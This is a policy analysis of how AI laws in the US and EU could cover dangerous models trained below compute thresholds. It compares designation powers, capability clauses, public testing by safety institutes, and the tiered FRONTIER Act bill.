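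The most informative test questions about pathogens or attacks are too hazardous to send to 1,000 developers, and once some of them leak into training data, a high score is weak evidence of a model's abilities. A public body could keep the questions secret by hosting them on its own servers and letting developers connect their language models. A protein model can't answer questions, so its developer would need a different screen, perhaps a questionnaire about the training data and intended uses, like the calculator RAND is building.

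### A lower compute line in risky fields

Legislators could keep the general threshold and set a lower one for models in particular fields, as the revoked 2023 executive order did by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The added burden would fall on developers in that field, which in biology are mostly universities, while small developers in other fields would keep the exemption.

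A lower compute threshold for a specific field works best where the field is easy to define and compute tracks danger. Biology is fairly easy to define, but compute is a poor measure of danger there, so even a low threshold would still exempt a small model trained on dangerous data. Cybersecurity is hard to define because a model's skill at breaking software comes largely from its general programming skill. A lower threshold for "cyber models" would therefore cover either almost nothing or every coding assistant.

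For biological models, training data might be a better trigger than compute. A developer knows before training whether its dataset includes viruses that infect humans, and checking a list of sources costs far less than testing a model. Such a rule would probably reach many fewer laboratories than a compute threshold low enough to include the open version of ESM3. It would burden researchers who study dangerous viruses in order to stop them, so it would be fair only if complying were cheap or publicly funded. It would also need to cover fine-tuning, or it would miss developers who add the data later.

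### Covering models that perform as well as those above the line

Early versions of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks for leading models. Legislators dropped the second group before the bill reached Governor Newsom.

A clause covering any model that matches a covered model's capabilities deals directly with efficiency gains and distillation. A company that matched a covered model with a tenth of the compute would have the same duties as its larger rival, including the duty to test. The developer would pay for the testing, but the clause would reach only capable firms with good methods. DeepSeek is the usual example.

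Its main weakness is that a developer can't be sure whether the law applies until it has trained and tested the model. The words "reasonably be expected" protect a developer who made an honest forecast, but they also leave room for developers to skew their forecasts to just below the threshold. A startup with seven employees and no lawyer would find this test harder to apply than a FLOP count.

The clause also broadens over time if the reference point is fixed. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a model matching a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2028. At today's prices the 2028 run would cost about $2 million, so within four years the clause would cover startups its drafters did not have in mind. Raising the reference point with the frontier would keep startups out, but it would also exempt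 models as dangerous as those testers worried about in 2024.

General benchmarks would also miss a model that is mediocre at mathematics and general knowledge but very good at one dangerous subject. A clause that compared models on tests of dangerous capabilities would do better, but it would be almost the same as giving every model a short test, with frontier models' scores as the threshold.

### Letting a regulator name models below the line

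The EU AI Act lets the European Commission classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even when its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, how autonomously the model can work, and how many people use it. A provider can ask for a reassessment starting six months after the decision.

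This design costs small developers the least, because the regulator would contact almost none of them. Officials pay for the search, and only the few providers they name pay for testing. If someone releases a small model that is unexpectedly good at finding software flaws, the Commission can also act without waiting for legislators to change the threshold.

The design fails if nobody monitors small models, because the Commission can designate only models it knows about. It most needs test results for small models, which developers below the compute threshold don't have to produce. Some of its criteria also reflect a model's popularity. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market once 10,000 registered business users can use it, but a model that a few hundred skilled people use could matter more for biological or cyber risks.

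Designation often comes too late for open-weight models as well, because the provider's new duties would begin after the weights were public. The power covers only general-purpose models, so it would probably not apply to biological models like ESM3.

Test results make a designation power much stronger. If a public institute regularly screened new models, the scientists could base their alerts on the results, and the Commission could designate a model within weeks of a worrying score. Without a designation power, California could respond to a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations only by passing another law.

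### Making compliance cheaper for small firms

Another approach keeps the compute threshold where it is and gives small companies above it lighter duties. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, written for providers of models with systemic risk, allows small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones with fewer than 750 employees, to give less detail in their reports to the Commission's AI Office. These companies can also ask the AI Office for help when they need outside evaluators.

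These concessions reduce paperwork, but companies that have to test their models spend more on the testing. A company with 30 employees and a model above 10^25 FLOP must still evaluate it with up-to-date methods, and specialists charge small and large companies the same. The concessions also do nothing about dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers have no safety duties to simplify. They are useful because they would make a lower threshold easier for small firms to comply with. A legislature that moved the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP could ask small firms for a short report and a standard test instead of the full set of duties.

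Sharing test results could save much more. Suppose ten startups fine-tune the same open-weight model. If each paid for a full test, the total would be $5 million. If the original developer paid for one full test and each startup ran a $5,000 screen to see what its fine-tuning had changed, the total would be $550,000.

The code of practice relaxes some duties, including the use of outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks for the risk in question, and the provider must know enough about the reference model to compare the two. The rule mostly helps companies that already have a tested model, because they know their own models well. A startup would rarely know enough about a rival's closed model to qualify.

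Sharing test results can break down because developers who can rely on each other's results have a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the tests. Original developers may also refuse to share detailed results for fear of being blamed if a startup misapplies them. And a screen may miss what fine-tuning added if the startup trained its model on a subject the original tests didn't cover. A regulator could ask for a full test in those cases and accept the shared result in all others.

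### Testing at public expense

Government institutes already test some models that no law requires anyone to test. The UK's AISI has measured the cyber abilities of open-weight models, and it worked with its American counterpart, CAISI, on Kimi K3. Taxpayers fund this testing, which is reasonable because most of the people it protects have no connection to the developer. Developers of open-weight models may not have to cooperate, since anyone can download and run those models.

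A bipartisan draft bill from the US House in June 2026 would have given this work more support. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, whose tasks would include evaluating AI systems. It would also set up a testbed programme, run by three federal agencies, where public and private laboratories could work together on evaluations. On the invented figures above, the $15 million programme of screening and full tests would take 15% of the $100 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately each year.

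The draft's sponsors have since split it into smaller bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in July the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Even a well-funded institute would have to choose which models to test, because qualified testers are scarcer than money. It would test the best-known open models first, which are also the ones outside researchers study most, and might never get to a university's protein tool or a startup's closed model. An institute could set aside part of its budget for models picked at random, which would give legislators their first real estimate of p, the share of models below the line that are dangerous. If 300 randomly chosen models below the line all turned out to be harmless, p would very probably be under 1%. With the invented figures, that would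 be enough to rule out full testing for everyone, but not a screen.

An institute without legal powers can't delay a release, as the Kimi K3 case showed. Publicly funded testing of open models therefore protects people mainly by telling defenders what to expect, unless a law lets somebody act on the results before the weights are released.

### Duties that grow with the developer

The most developed American proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it.

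| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; serious safety incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | As above, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly compliance audit; registration and a fee; regular summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models |
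| Very large frontier developer | As above, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | A federally licensed assessor reviews, at least every six months, whether the company reduces catastrophic risk enough |

The middle tier comes close to requiring testing. A large frontier developer would have to follow a framework that explains how it assesses whether each model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Under the state laws, companies can limit their testing by promising little. The department's requirements could prevent this, depending on how it wrote them.

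A run of 10^26 FLOP may cost about $1.7 billion, including the developer's earlier experiments, so most developers above the compute threshold would meet the $1 billion spending criterion within a few years. Membership in the middle tier would then depend on whether they had earned $50 million.

A startup with customers would usually exceed that revenue threshold. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if its model were among the strongest in the world. That is an odd result for a rule about catastrophic risk, and a criterion based on spending alone would avoid it.

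Companies can also change tiers quickly, because the bill measures revenue and spending on the first day of every month. A startup that became a large frontier developer would have to publish its framework and hire an auditor within 90 days or by one year after the law took effect, whichever was later. It might struggle to find an auditor in time while they are scarce.

In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the bill's Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin says it covers only a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem", and ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development. The upper two tiers do require such investment, but the lowest has no minimum size and carries penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The state laws fine only large developers for failing to publish or report, so a small company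 above 10^26 would risk heavier penalties under the federal bill.

The bill counts the compute of "the original training run" together with any later modifications, but it is unclear whether a startup that fine-tunes another company's model must count the original run. If so, a startup that made a small change to a very large open model could face the daily penalty for a missing report.

The bill's definitions depend on compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena writes that it would set obligations according to what a system can do. It imposes no duties on the developer of a distilled model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of specialised biological models of any size are also exempt, because the bill covers only foundation models trained on broad data.

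The bill's emergency powers would also exclude developers below the compute threshold, though they would cover even the smallest frontier developer. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days, renewable, on a full one. To catch dangerous small models, a legislature could extend this power to any model, whatever its training compute. This would not burden harmless small developers, since an order would require a finding about a specific model. But an order would still come too late for weights that were already public.

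The rule for updating the thresholds is the weakest part of the bill for catching dangerous small models. Every two years, the responsible official at the Department of Commerce would have to review the compute, revenue and spending figures. The official should set each one to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in chips and algorithms. Better algorithms make smaller models more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the compute figure. But the bill allows the official only to raise it, so the review could not bring exempt models under the bill if they became dangerous.

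The bill would also limit what states could do about the gap. As introduced, it would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. That wording is not limited to developers above 10^26, so a state that required small developers to publish screening test results would risk losing in court.

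Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a July 23 referral to two committees. Saxena reports that Obernolte told a broadband industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. He also said Congress could combine the safety rules with the rest of the package for a floor vote in December.

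The November elections then gave Democrats both chambers of the next Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lau, Frame and colleagues relay a Politico report that the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. They add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects support from both parties for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, since a Republican president would have to sign it.

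The rewrite matters for small models mainly because of its effect on state law. Trahan published a summary on November 19, without the full text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the rewrite would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. California could then keep the federal tiers for large developers and add its own screening test, or a power to designate models, below 10^26. Industry groups oppose such variation. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a Washington panel on December 1 that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most. He has a point about screening tests in particular, because most of the savings from a cheap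 test would disappear if a startup had to take a different one in every state. States that add a test would therefore do well to accept each other's results.
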